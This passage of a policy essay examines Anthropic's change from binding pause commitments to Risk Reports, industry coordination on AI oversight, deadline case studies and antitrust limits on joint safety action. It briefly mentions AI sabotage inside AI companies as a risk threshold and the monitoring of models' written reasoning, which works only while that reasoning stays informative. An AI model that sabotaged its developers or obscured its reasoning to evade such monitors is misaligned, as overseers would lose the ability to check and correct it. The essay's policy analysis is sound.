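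| Publication | Summaries of test and safeguard reports when a model is deployed | Risk Reports every three to six months |
| Outside checks | Expert advice and a yearly review of procedure | A yearly review of procedure, and public review of some Risk Reports |

The effect is clearest for a model that could dramatically speed up AI research. Both versions set this threshold at roughly two years of progress in a single year, based on the average rate from 2018 to 2024. In version 2.2, Anthropic measured progress by effective training compute, which combines the amount of computing with improvements in method. It estimated that this had grown about 35-fold a year over that period, so two years' progress is 35 × 35, or about 1,200-fold, which it rounded to 1,000. A model that reached the threshold needed, at a minimum, enough security to protect its weights from state-level attackers.

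Version 3.0 recommends security of about that standard for the industry but no longer requires Anthropic to have it. Anthropic plans to work towards it by completing ambitious research projects on security. It also plans to keep and analyse records of all its critical development work, assess its models' alignment systematically, and publish the results.

Anthropic lists its goals for this work in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. It has committed to grade its progress publicly and to try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot meet it. It has met several goals so far. By April it had launched the planned security projects, and in October it finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters, almost three months early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The system had to match the combined findings of everyone in the company's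 bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such flaws, and Anthropic made that comparison itself.

Risk Reports cover all of Anthropic's public models and any internal models that pose significant additional risks. In each report, the company must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally approve the report. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body, must also approve the report.

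Under version 3.0, Anthropic still promises a delay in two situations, both involving a model above the AI research threshold. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that case and its own safeguards are worse than theirs.

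Neither situation covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is probably when a delay would matter most. Anthropic may also rarely have a clear lead. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that the leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

### Anthropic's reasons

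Anthropic's main argument is that a pause by one company could leave the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. That company would be like the lone pioneer in the six-lab example, except that its departure might also harm people outside the labs.

This is plausible, but it assumes that rivals would carry on at much the same speed, when they might slow down if one of their strongest competitors did. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that when Anthropic races to the front to set a good example, it also induces others to race. If so, its decision to keep going has a downside that the argument against a lone pause leaves out.

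Anthropic also found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Two weeks before it changed the policy, Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, though it concluded that its latest model could not.

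Ambiguous results are a good reason to rewrite the thresholds but a weaker reason to drop the promise to pause, because version 2.2 already required the company to assume the worst when in doubt. The ambiguity did more damage to Anthropic's hope of persuading other companies and governments to act by showing them evidence that a model had crossed a threshold, because uncertain results were unpersuasive.

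Anthropic also argued that it might be impossible for the company to achieve the highest levels of protection alone. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that stopping the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic deserves some credit for not defining its higher safety levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them. But the old policy required the company to stop if it could not protect a model, so the promise was meant to deal with this same difficulty.

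### Did Anthropic break its word?

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A footnote in version 2.2 supports him, since it allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

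In February, however, Anthropic did not claim that a rival had done this. It said that the situation it worried about, in which it would pause alone, "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. It made the change under its general power to amend the policy, which requires the board's approval and consultation with the Trust. Anthropic had the right to do this, but a reader of the footnote could reasonably have expected the promise to last until a rival's conduct gave Anthropic a reason to abandon it.

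The criticism grew in November, when Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Within a week it had more than 1,000 signatories, according to the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center objected to the loss of the unilateral commitments to pause and accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills. Anthropic did weaken its pledges, but "quietly" is unfair, since it announced the February change, explained it at length and kept the earlier versions online.

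Twelve days after the statement, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its alignment and protect its weights. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. So Anthropic was willing to delay training and release without a rule requiring it, even though Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

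These delays are better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than the wording of its policy. But nobody outside the company could have required them, and Anthropic can end them when it likes. Amodei hoped to formalise the new measures over time, but on 2 December the latest version of the policy was still 3.4, from July.

### Replacement or weakening?

A new safety policy can fairly be called a replacement if it covers the same risks as the old one, binds the company as firmly, and allows at least as much outside checking. If it falls short on any of these, people lose some protection, even if the new policy is better in other ways.

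Version 3.0 covers mostly the same risks. It adds a threshold for AI systems that could carry out serious sabotage, especially inside AI companies. But its table of thresholds leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons, for which version 2.2 required safeguards. It also leaves out cyberattacks, which version 2.2 listed as a danger to investigate but did not require safeguards against. The omission of cyberattacks is hard to understand, since Amodei's November essay cites them as an example of how people could misuse AI.

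The new policy is less binding. Anthropic still commits to maintaining its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, but for more capable models it no longer requires itself to stop and must instead explain why it is going ahead.

Outside checking has improved, though less than readers of the new reports might think. Anthropic now has to publish its reasoning regularly instead of mainly when it releases a model. But public review by an outside expert is required only when a Risk Report covers a model above the AI research threshold and omits information important for judging the risk. Anthropic decides whether a model is above the threshold. In April the company made this safeguard more independent by giving the Trust the power to request reviews itself and approve the reviewers.

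Version 3.0 is therefore weaker, though it improves reporting. It also leaves a gap in protection. Anthropic ended its own promise because it thought the highest risks needed collective rules, but those rules did not yet exist. It could have kept the promise until the Trust or an independent evaluator decided that a rival had met the conditions in the footnote.

Anthropic's best defense of the change is that a promise its leaders no longer expected to keep would have given people false confidence. That would justify telling the public promptly, but it would not make the new policy as protective as the old one.

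### How other labs allow for careless rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, has a clause similar to Anthropic's old footnote. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. But it must judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is more open-ended and warns that the company's adoption of the measures may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

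A single careless developer could therefore give several labs a reason to weaken their safeguards, and each lab that did so would give the next a stronger reason. OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay stronger than the careless developer's limits this only slightly. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and a newcomer's rated 2, OpenAI could drop to 3 and still meet the condition, so most of the protection would depend on its judgement about the overall risk. An independent body could make that judgement more credibly, since a lab that wants to release a model has a motive to find its rivals careless.

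Anthropic's new policy also requires it to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if that safeguard is much better and Anthropic could match it at similar cost. Anthropic need not delay a model in the meantime. The requirement could spread good methods, but only if companies reveal enough about their safeguards for others to compare them.

In June 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic thought it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development, and planned to study how to make that credible. The same month, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, rather than private companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules. The two positions are compatible, because a government-mandated pause for everyone would remove Anthropic's main objection to pausing.

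### Six companies and a common timetable

The White House has since tried to coordinate the companies on oversight, though not on a pause. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, and the accord's commitments are voluntary. Amodei wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company with access like an employee's.

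Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Common dates should make it easier for each company to act, as they did for the websites that adopted IPv6 together in 2012. No company has to bear the expense of an audit, or the embarrassment of a bad one, while its competitors avoid both. However, the auditors are due a month before the standards, so any who start immediately will have to judge each company against its own policy, and those policies differ. It would be reasonable to use January to agree on contracts and access, and to begin the formal audits once the standards exist.

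The audits could also make Anthropic's remaining promise more useful. Anthropic has to match its competitors' safeguards or delay only if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can contain catastrophic risk. Companies seldom know this much about one another, and independent audits could supply some of the evidence. But the accord's timetable covers only six companies, one of which, Nvidia, mainly makes chips. A single careless developer outside this group, for example in China, could release Anthropic from the promise if that developer was close to building a comparable model.

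A promise that depends on a smaller group would be harder for one developer to undo. Like the three founders in the six-lab example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could each promise to hold back any model above a shared threshold until an auditor accepted the case that it was safe. Each promise would apply only while the other two companies kept theirs. None of the three would have to pause alone, though they would still risk losing ground to other developers.

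## When hard deadlines hold and when they slip

The six companies that agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 would break a promise, but not a law, if they were late. Many deadlines are backed by more than a promise. An operator can enforce a *switch-off deadline* by stopping the old system on the date, as the ARPANET's managers did in 1983. Under a *penalty deadline*, people can carry on in the old way but risk a fine or a ban. A *failure deadline* is based on an estimate of when the old protection will stop working, which may be sooner than the date officials write into a rule.

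US railroads missed a penalty deadline in 2015 and met a later one in 2020. The European Union postponed a penalty deadline for high-risk AI systems weeks before it arrived. The US government has brought forward a failure deadline for replacing encryption that quantum computers could break.

### Automatic brakes on American trains

Positive Train Control (PTC) automatically stops a train before it hits another train, takes a curve too fast or enters a section where people are working on the track. In October 2008, a month after a collision near Los Angeles killed 25 people, Congress required PTC on many main lines and gave railroads until 31 December 2015 to install it. PTC supplements the older signals, so nobody could enforce the deadline by switching them off, and a railroad that missed it could physically run its trains as before.

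As early as August 2013, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that most railroads expected to be late (*Positive Train Control*, 2013). GAO reviewed 29 railroads again for its September 2015 report, also titled *Positive Train Control*. The other figures in the table come from an October 2015 news report, the Department of Transportation, and the industry's safety regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020). The figures measure different things, so they show the direction of progress better than its speed.

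| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| August 2013 | Most railroads expect to miss the 2015 deadline |
| September 2015 | 20 of 29 railroads expect to finish one to five years late, and 3 have no completion date |
| October 2015 | 31% of locomotives equipped, after more than $5 billion of spending |
| Around the end of 2018 | Four railroads report that they have finished |
| 29 December 2020 | PTC running on all 57,536 required route miles |

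Officials mostly blamed the difficulty of the work. GAO noted that PTC affects almost every part of running a main line. Nearly all the railroads were adding it to existing equipment. They also run trains on one another's tracks, so each company's locomotives had to work with the others' systems. Five of the railroads in the 2015 review expected to have PTC working on their own tracks in time, but GAO warned that delays at other companies could keep them from using it fully.

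The regulator had also kept poor track of who was late. *Many Railroads Will Not Have Required Safety Technology by Deadline* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) reports that GAO found the regulator's information to Congress about compliance overly broad and asked for updates on each company.

By September 2015 the railroads were warning that they would probably have to shut down major corridors unless Congress postponed the deadline, as METRO Magazine's *GAO* (2015) reported. An earlier attempt to postpone it had stalled in May, after an Amtrak derailment in Philadelphia killed eight people. But enforcing the law would now have stranded passengers and freight across the country. In October Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and allowed the regulator to grant up to two more years.

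GAO had recommended granting extensions case by case, but Congress gave every railroad the first three years and applied GAO's approach only to the last two. To get those two years, Amtrak and the largest freight railroads had to have PTC in use, or in approved trials with ordinary trains, on most of the territories or route miles where the law required it. A smaller railroad generally had to have begun trials on at least one part of its network. Each company also had to certify in writing that it would finish by the date in its new schedule, and the regulator could not accept a schedule that ran past 31 December 2020.

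The regulator announced completion two days before that date. All 41 railroads still covered by the law had made their systems work with one another, according to AASHTO Journal's *PTC Technology in Place on Mandated Rail Lines*. The conditions probably helped a good deal, because a railroad that had done nothing by 2018 could not get more time. By 2020 the regulator was also identifying individual railroads at risk of being late. But the technology had matured too, which makes the effect of the better rules hard to isolate. A deadline that was unrealistic in 2015 might have been met five years later even under a worse law.

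During the five extra years, in December 2017, an Amtrak train derailed at high speed near DuPont, Washington, killing three people on a line where PTC was not yet in use. Meeting the deadline also did not prove that PTC worked well everywhere. Less than three weeks before the deadline, the Amtrak Office of Inspector General's *Safety and Security* (2020) reported that Amtrak could not fully measure how reliable its system was.

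### Encryption that has to go before quantum computers arrive

Most encrypted connections begin with *key establishment*, in which two machines agree on a secret key over an open network. Digital signatures show who produced a file or message, and also protect web certificates. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the usual methods for both jobs. Nobody has built one. According to GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026), most industry experts expect one, possibly as soon as the 2030s, but estimates vary widely.

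The deadline for protecting some secrets falls long before a capable quantum computer exists, because an eavesdropper can store encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. Suppose an embassy sends messages that must stay secret for 15 years, and the first such computer appears in 2036. The embassy would have had to change its encryption by 2021 to protect all of them. If it changes in 2030, an eavesdropper will be able to read nine years of messages before their 15 years are up. A forged signature is mostly useful only once the computer exists, which helps to explain why signatures have a later deadline.

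The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets cryptographic standards for civilian agencies, published three quantum-resistant standards in August 2024. The National Security Agency (NSA) sets separate rules for military and intelligence systems. These are the main US dates as they stood in early December 2026:

| Date | What changes | Who set the date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms | NSA |
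| 31 December 2030 | The most sensitive civilian federal systems must use them for key establishment | Executive order, June 2026 |
| After 2030 | RSA and elliptic-curve methods deprecated | NIST |
| 31 December 2031 | The same sensitive systems must use them for signatures | Executive order, June 2026 |
| 2035 | Remaining civilian federal systems finish | White House budget office |
| After 2035 | RSA and elliptic-curve methods disallowed | NIST |

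Before June, the target for the whole federal government was 2035. The Hacker News (2026) calculated that the order brought the date for the most sensitive systems forward by four to five years. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes this as moving the federal deadline for completing the transition to 2030. The budget office's narrower instructions, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), set out five phases and leave the less sensitive systems until 2035.

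NIST became stricter in October. Its 2024 draft would have deprecated only the weaker key sizes after 2030, but the final version deprecates every approved size, according to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026). Older and lower-risk systems have five more years between deprecation and the ban, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

Adoption is uneven. By October 2025, more than half of human web traffic through Cloudflare used quantum-resistant key establishment. A few companies make most browsers and run many of the servers, so they could switch it on without users doing anything. Government agencies have had a harder time. None of the 24 that GAO examined had fully carried out three basic preparations, which included listing where they used cryptography and estimating what they would need to spend. GAO attributed this partly to missing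 expertise and a lack of procedures for those two tasks. Its evidence comes from a restricted September 2025 report, so some agencies may have caught up since, especially as they all had to submit migration plans by 22 October 2026.

Even so, the timetable is tight. NIST thinks that moving deployed technology to the new algorithms could take 10 to 20 years, but the deadline for key establishment is little more than six years after the standards. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) quotes NIST's warning that the dates "leave little margin". Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare have set a target of 2029.

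The NSA's purchasing rule may turn out to be the most effective of these measures, because a supplier whose product lacks the new algorithms loses the sale, while an agency that is late with its existing systems can ask for more time. The rule also stops the installed base of older systems from growing, as did the payment card industry's ban on old versions of TLS in new systems. The NSA has warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*).

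Just before the rule was to take effect, at about the start of December, Anthropic published research that weakens the mathematical basis of two of the new standards, ML-KEM for key establishment and ML-DSA for signatures. The company reported no practical way to break them but became "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. An organisation that had put off the change might see this as a reason to keep waiting, since it could otherwise have to replace its encryption twice.

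Waiting would still leave it with methods that a quantum computer could break. It can instead use a *hybrid*, which combines an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to defeat both. Vought warns that hybrids are complicated and expensive, and recommends designing systems so that administrators can change algorithms without rewriting the software. The third standard, SLH-DSA, does not depend on the mathematics that Anthropic studied, so it can serve as a fallback for signatures, though it is slower and bulkier.

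The monitoring of models' written reasoning has a failure deadline too, since it works only while that reasoning stays informative.

### The EU's rules for high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act requires makers of *high-risk* systems, such as software that screens job or loan applicants, to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight, among other duties. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products that already had safety rules, such as medical devices.

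The Act states the duties in general terms and leaves the detail to technical standards. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026, the European Commission asked two standards bodies for the standards in May 2023 and expected them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline. In June 2025 the Commission set a new one of August 2025, which they also missed.

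In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the duties in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, the duties would have begun some months after the Commission confirmed the standards were ready, and at the latest on 2 December 2027 for systems such as recruitment software and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Parliament and the member states made these two latest dates the fixed deadlines. They adopted the change, which gave most high-risk systems another 16 months, less than ten weeks before the original deadline.

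Fixed dates are easier to plan for. They also avoid giving companies, which help write the standards, an incentive to delay their own obligations by working slowly. But a fixed date can again arrive before the standards are ready. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

EU banks welcomed the delay to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, but from August they still had to tell customers when they were talking to a chatbot, Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*. A bank can do that without waiting for a standards committee. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thought the high-risk rules were too demanding in the first place and objected that the EU had only bought itself time. People applying for jobs and loans could object instead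 that they will wait longer for protections the EU had promised them.

### How an expected extension weakens a deadline

Preparing for a deadline costs money, so a company that expects an extension may do better to wait. The Commission estimates that compliance costs €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). Suppose a company would spend €300,000 to get ten such systems ready. If it waits and the date holds, it pays an extra €200,000 in fines and rushed work. If the date moves, it saves €50,000 because it keeps its money for longer and does not have to redo work once the standards appear.

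Waiting saves the company €50,000 if the deadline is extended and costs it €200,000 if it isn't. If *p* is the probability of an extension, waiting saves money on average when 50,000*p* is greater than 200,000(1 − *p*), so *p* must be above 80 per cent. But if the company thinks late companies would overwhelm regulators, and so expects to lose only €100,000 without an extension, it will wait whenever it thinks the chance of an extension is above two-thirds.

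An extension also becomes more likely as more companies wait, because it is harder for a regulator to punish them all or to do without their products. Expectations about whether a deadline will hold can therefore be self-fulfilling. The railroads' trade association had been asking for more time for years before 2015. Its requests may have described the engineering honestly, but each railroad could also learn from them that it would be one of many if it was late.

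When the date moves, companies that prepared on time have spent money that their competitors kept, and the prepared companies are likely to remember this at the next deadline. A regulator can reduce the damage by making extra time depend on progress, as the railroad regulator did in 2018. If extensions go only to companies that have finished half their systems, *p* falls to zero for a company that has done nothing, and waiting costs it €200,000.

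A deadline can stay credible after one postponement. The railroads met their final deadline after missing the original one, and the payment card industry kept to its second deadline for TLS. In both cases the extra time came with obligations. The EU's new dates, by contrast, apply to every company, whether or not it had begun to prepare.

### When postponing is the better choice

Keeping a deadline to protect credibility can be reckless if nobody knows who is ready. An extension makes sense if the old protection still works and someone uses the extra time to find out who is at risk, as ICANN did after it postponed changing the DNS root key in 2017.

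By this test the EU's decision was defensible but poorly designed. Companies could legally have complied without official standards, but each would have had to work out for itself what the Act's general terms required, and small companies would have found that hardest. Some might have withdrawn useful products. But the EU could have kept the original date for duties that depend little on the standards, such as keeping basic records, or required companies to register what they were already using. Registration would also have given regulators a list of who had to be ready by December 2027.

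By the autumn of 2015, Congress could not avoid extending the railroads' deadline. It would have done better to act in 2013, when GAO first reported that most railroads would be late. It could then have offered extensions to individual companies in return for trials on their busiest passenger lines. Congress lost most of its bargaining power by waiting until the last few months.

### Conditions under which the dates held

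Half a dozen deadlines are too few to prove a rule, but where deadlines held, the people in charge could enforce them without doing much wider harm. The ARPANET's managers could cut off one late host without shutting down the network, and browser makers dropped old versions of TLS when these carried less than 1 per cent of connections. A large penalty achieves little if imposing it would hurt the public more than the offender. Enforcing the railways' deadline in 2015, for example, would have meant closing the main lines, which Congress was not willing to do.

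A usable replacement also existed well before the deadline. Most websites already supported TLS 1.2 when the browser makers announced their deadline, and the railroads that got until 2020 generally had PTC running somewhere by 2018. The EU, by contrast, had no complete set of standards to offer. The regulator announced a date for LIBOR before much of the work on replacements was done, but it allowed more than four years for that work.

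Enforcers who met their deadlines usually knew which organisations were late. The ARPANET's managers had weekly surveys of every host, and by 2020 the railroad regulator had learned to track each company individually. They also gave extra time to individual organisations that had explained their delays or shown progress, so one organisation's delay did not postpone the deadline for the others.

The move to quantum-resistant encryption meets some of these conditions. The replacements exist, though there are new doubts about two of them, and the purchasing rule is easy to enforce. But if an agency has not listed where it uses the old algorithms, neither it nor the White House can know whether it will be ready in 2030. The EU's next deadline looks less likely to hold. If most of the standards are still missing in mid-2027, companies will have good reason to expect another extension, and some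 will stop preparing.

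## What coordinated the parties, and what went wrong

Enforcing a deadline takes power over the people who have to meet it. In the seven cases compared here, that power ranged from one agency's control of a whole network to none. The Internet's basic protocol has two rows in the table because its two replacements went so differently.

| Case | Who could end the old protocol | Who had to move | Did old and new work together? | How anyone measured use | End date | Result |
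|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCP | The agency that ran the ARPANET | About 200 hosts | Through relays, or hosts with both | Weekly connection tests | 1 January 1983 | Blocked on time, with exemptions for months |
| IPv4 | Nobody | Over 70,000 networks | Through translators, or machines with both | Share of Google's users with IPv6 | None | IPv6 reaches about half of Google's users; IPv4 remains |
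| SHA-1 and early TLS | Four browser makers | Public websites that still used them | Yes, which allowed downgrades | Browser statistics and scans of sites | 2017 and 2020 | Gone from main browsers, after some delays |
| DNS root key | ICANN | Every validating resolver | Both keys published, but only one signed | Signals from some resolvers; tests through advertisements | 11 October 2018 and 2026 | Few outages; some networks apparently turned validation off |
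| LIBOR | UK regulator and the panel banks | Everyone with a LIBOR contract | Yes, in separate contracts | Estimated value of contracts | 2021 to 2024 | Ended without serious disruption, at great expense |
| SWE-bench Verified | Each lab, for itself | Labs that reported scores | Yes, labs could report both | Labs' published reports | None | Anthropic stopped about six months after OpenAI; the suggested replacement was faulty |
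| MCP handshake | Maintainers, in new versions only | Thousands of servers and their clients | Only if one side supported both | Survey of 1,000 servers | None for old versions | Nearly three-quarters of identifiable servers still had only the old method |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Anthropic's board | One company | No | Not needed | 24 February 2026 | Weaker promise, better reporting |

The number of parties explains surprisingly little about how easily they coordinated. Four browser makers got a large part of the web to change, while two AI labs took half a year to stop reporting the same benchmark.

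### The power each mechanism needs

An operator's order works only if every user depends on something the operator controls, as every ARPANET host depended on the packet switches. Each AI lab has this power over its own agents and over customers who run its models on its machines. No one has it over all the labs, or over open-weight models, which people can download, alter and run themselves. A developer that finds a better safeguard for an open-weight model cannot make those people install it.

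Automatic updates need users' prior permission. ICANN could get a new key into most resolvers because programmers had already built in a way to accept one. In AI, the makers of agents and of MCP's development kits are best placed to do this. But an update can deliver a new protocol without putting it to use. The TypeScript kit's update delivered one, for example, but its clients still open with the old handshake by default.

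A gatekeeper needs something others want and a way to see which protocol they use. Browsers had both, since sites wanted visitors and every connection revealed its version of TLS. The makers of popular AI agents are in a similar position with tool servers. For oversight inside a lab, the gatekeeper would have to be someone with inside access, such as an auditor. But a lab can replace an auditor it finds too strict, so the auditor's refusal matters only if a regulator or a large customer requires approval.

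Getting competitors to move on one date takes a convener they all trust. The closest AI has to one is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three labs use it to share information about attempts to copy their models. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Amazon and Meta also belong, but Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI, and start-ups do not. Setting a date there would therefore leave out some of the developers most likely to need persuading.

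Contract fallbacks need consent, which is easiest to get before anyone knows who will gain from the change. Labs can write them into their policies, customers into their contracts and legislators into statutes. Fallbacks need less power over other people than any of the other mechanisms, but someone has to write them while the old protocol still works.

Law can bind parties that don't want to cooperate, and Congress even used it to rewrite private contracts. California and the EU already have some of this power over AI developers' safety frameworks. Procurement requires only a buyer with a large budget and can take effect sooner, but it doesn't affect developers that don't want to sell to that buyer.

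Anyone can make a recommendation, and recommendations tend to work when moving is easy, though not always. The advice to abandon SHA-1 had little effect for years. Thaler mentions that such advice can be strengthened by giving early adopters a lasting advantage, as Bitcoin did. An evaluator could offer a say in the design of a new oversight method to the first labs that adopt it.

The more successful transitions used several mechanisms in turn. With LIBOR, firms prepared because the regulator had set a date, willing firms switched under a voluntary agreement, and legislation dealt with bonds that nobody could amend. A similar sequence for AI labs might begin with a common date and end with a legal requirement for developers that ignored it. Rivals would have to agree on the common date, and competition law polices such agreements.

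### Can rival labs lawfully agree to change a safety practice?

Labs can probably agree on a common way to test or oversee models, but agreeing to hold models back carries much more legal risk. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, whatever the reasons for them. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that a court might see a joint pause as an agreement to limit output.

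Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a lab's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that lab stops work on it and other labs stop work on similar models. If each lab decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. Alternatively, each lab can sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend than a direct pact, but one lab's failure still keeps another's product off the market. A formal pact carries the most risk. The notification, verification and penalties that would make it effective would also help a plaintiff prove that the agreement existed.

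The labs could not count on safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to outsiders, but a cautious company lawyer would not want to rely on that.

None of this law was written with retiring a safety protocol in mind. The table is a rough interpretation of how the risk would vary.

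| What the labs agree to do | Probable risk under US law |
|---|---|
| Publish evidence against the old practice, then decide separately | Low, because they have not agreed on what to do |
| Adopt a common test or technical standard that others may also use | Fairly low, with the rule of reason likely to apply |
| Give up the old practice together, with nothing in its place | Higher, because they may be agreeing not to compete on safety |
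| Hold back models until the new practice works | Highest, because they are limiting output |

The third row has a loose European precedent. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Labs that want to drop a failing monitor should therefore publish evidence that it is failing and leave each company free to keep it.

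The last row would include the earlier idea that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI might each hold back their most capable models while the other two did the same. The six companies' promise to hire auditors by the end of December looks much safer, since it does not restrict what they sell. Felstead points out that a binding law would largely remove the problem, because obeying a statute is not a conspiracy. The White House accord is voluntary, so it probably would not give the same protection.

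Fear of antitrust law seems to limit cooperation. According to Just Security, the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify model copying, and had not discussed how to counter it. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, but only ones already on the market. Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that fear of regulators may explain this limit. The labs' accounts deserve some scepticism, because companies that want an exemption have a motive to emphasise how much the law inhibits them.

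On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down and for a narrow antitrust waiver to let rivals discuss it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI expressed support the same day. Six days later, four consumers sued the companies, alleging that they had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. The complaint is weak evidence of what a court would decide, but it shows that even a public exchange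 of support can lead to litigation.

#### The available guidance

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. In February 2026 they asked the public what new guidance should cover. Meanwhile, a company can request a *business review letter*, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a plan. ProMarket notes that the department issued several quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that a letter makes enforcement much less likely but doesn't rule it out.

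Just Security objects that these reviews often take months, which is too slow for an urgent security problem. That matters less for a planned replacement, because a lab that expects to retire a monitor next year has time to request a review. It also has time to set up a formal research venture under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to judge such ventures under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. The Act might cover joint testing of a new monitor, but it excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not cover a pause if the tests went badly.

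A bill introduced in July 2026, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would go further by protecting cooperation on several kinds of AI risk. These include substantial reductions in people's ability to oversee or disable AI, a category that fits the loss of a monitoring method especially well. Companies could coordinate delays if they notified the Justice Department first, but they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to address those risks. Just Security's account of the bill comes from supporters who helped develop it. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an attempt to put an exemption into the annual defence legislation.

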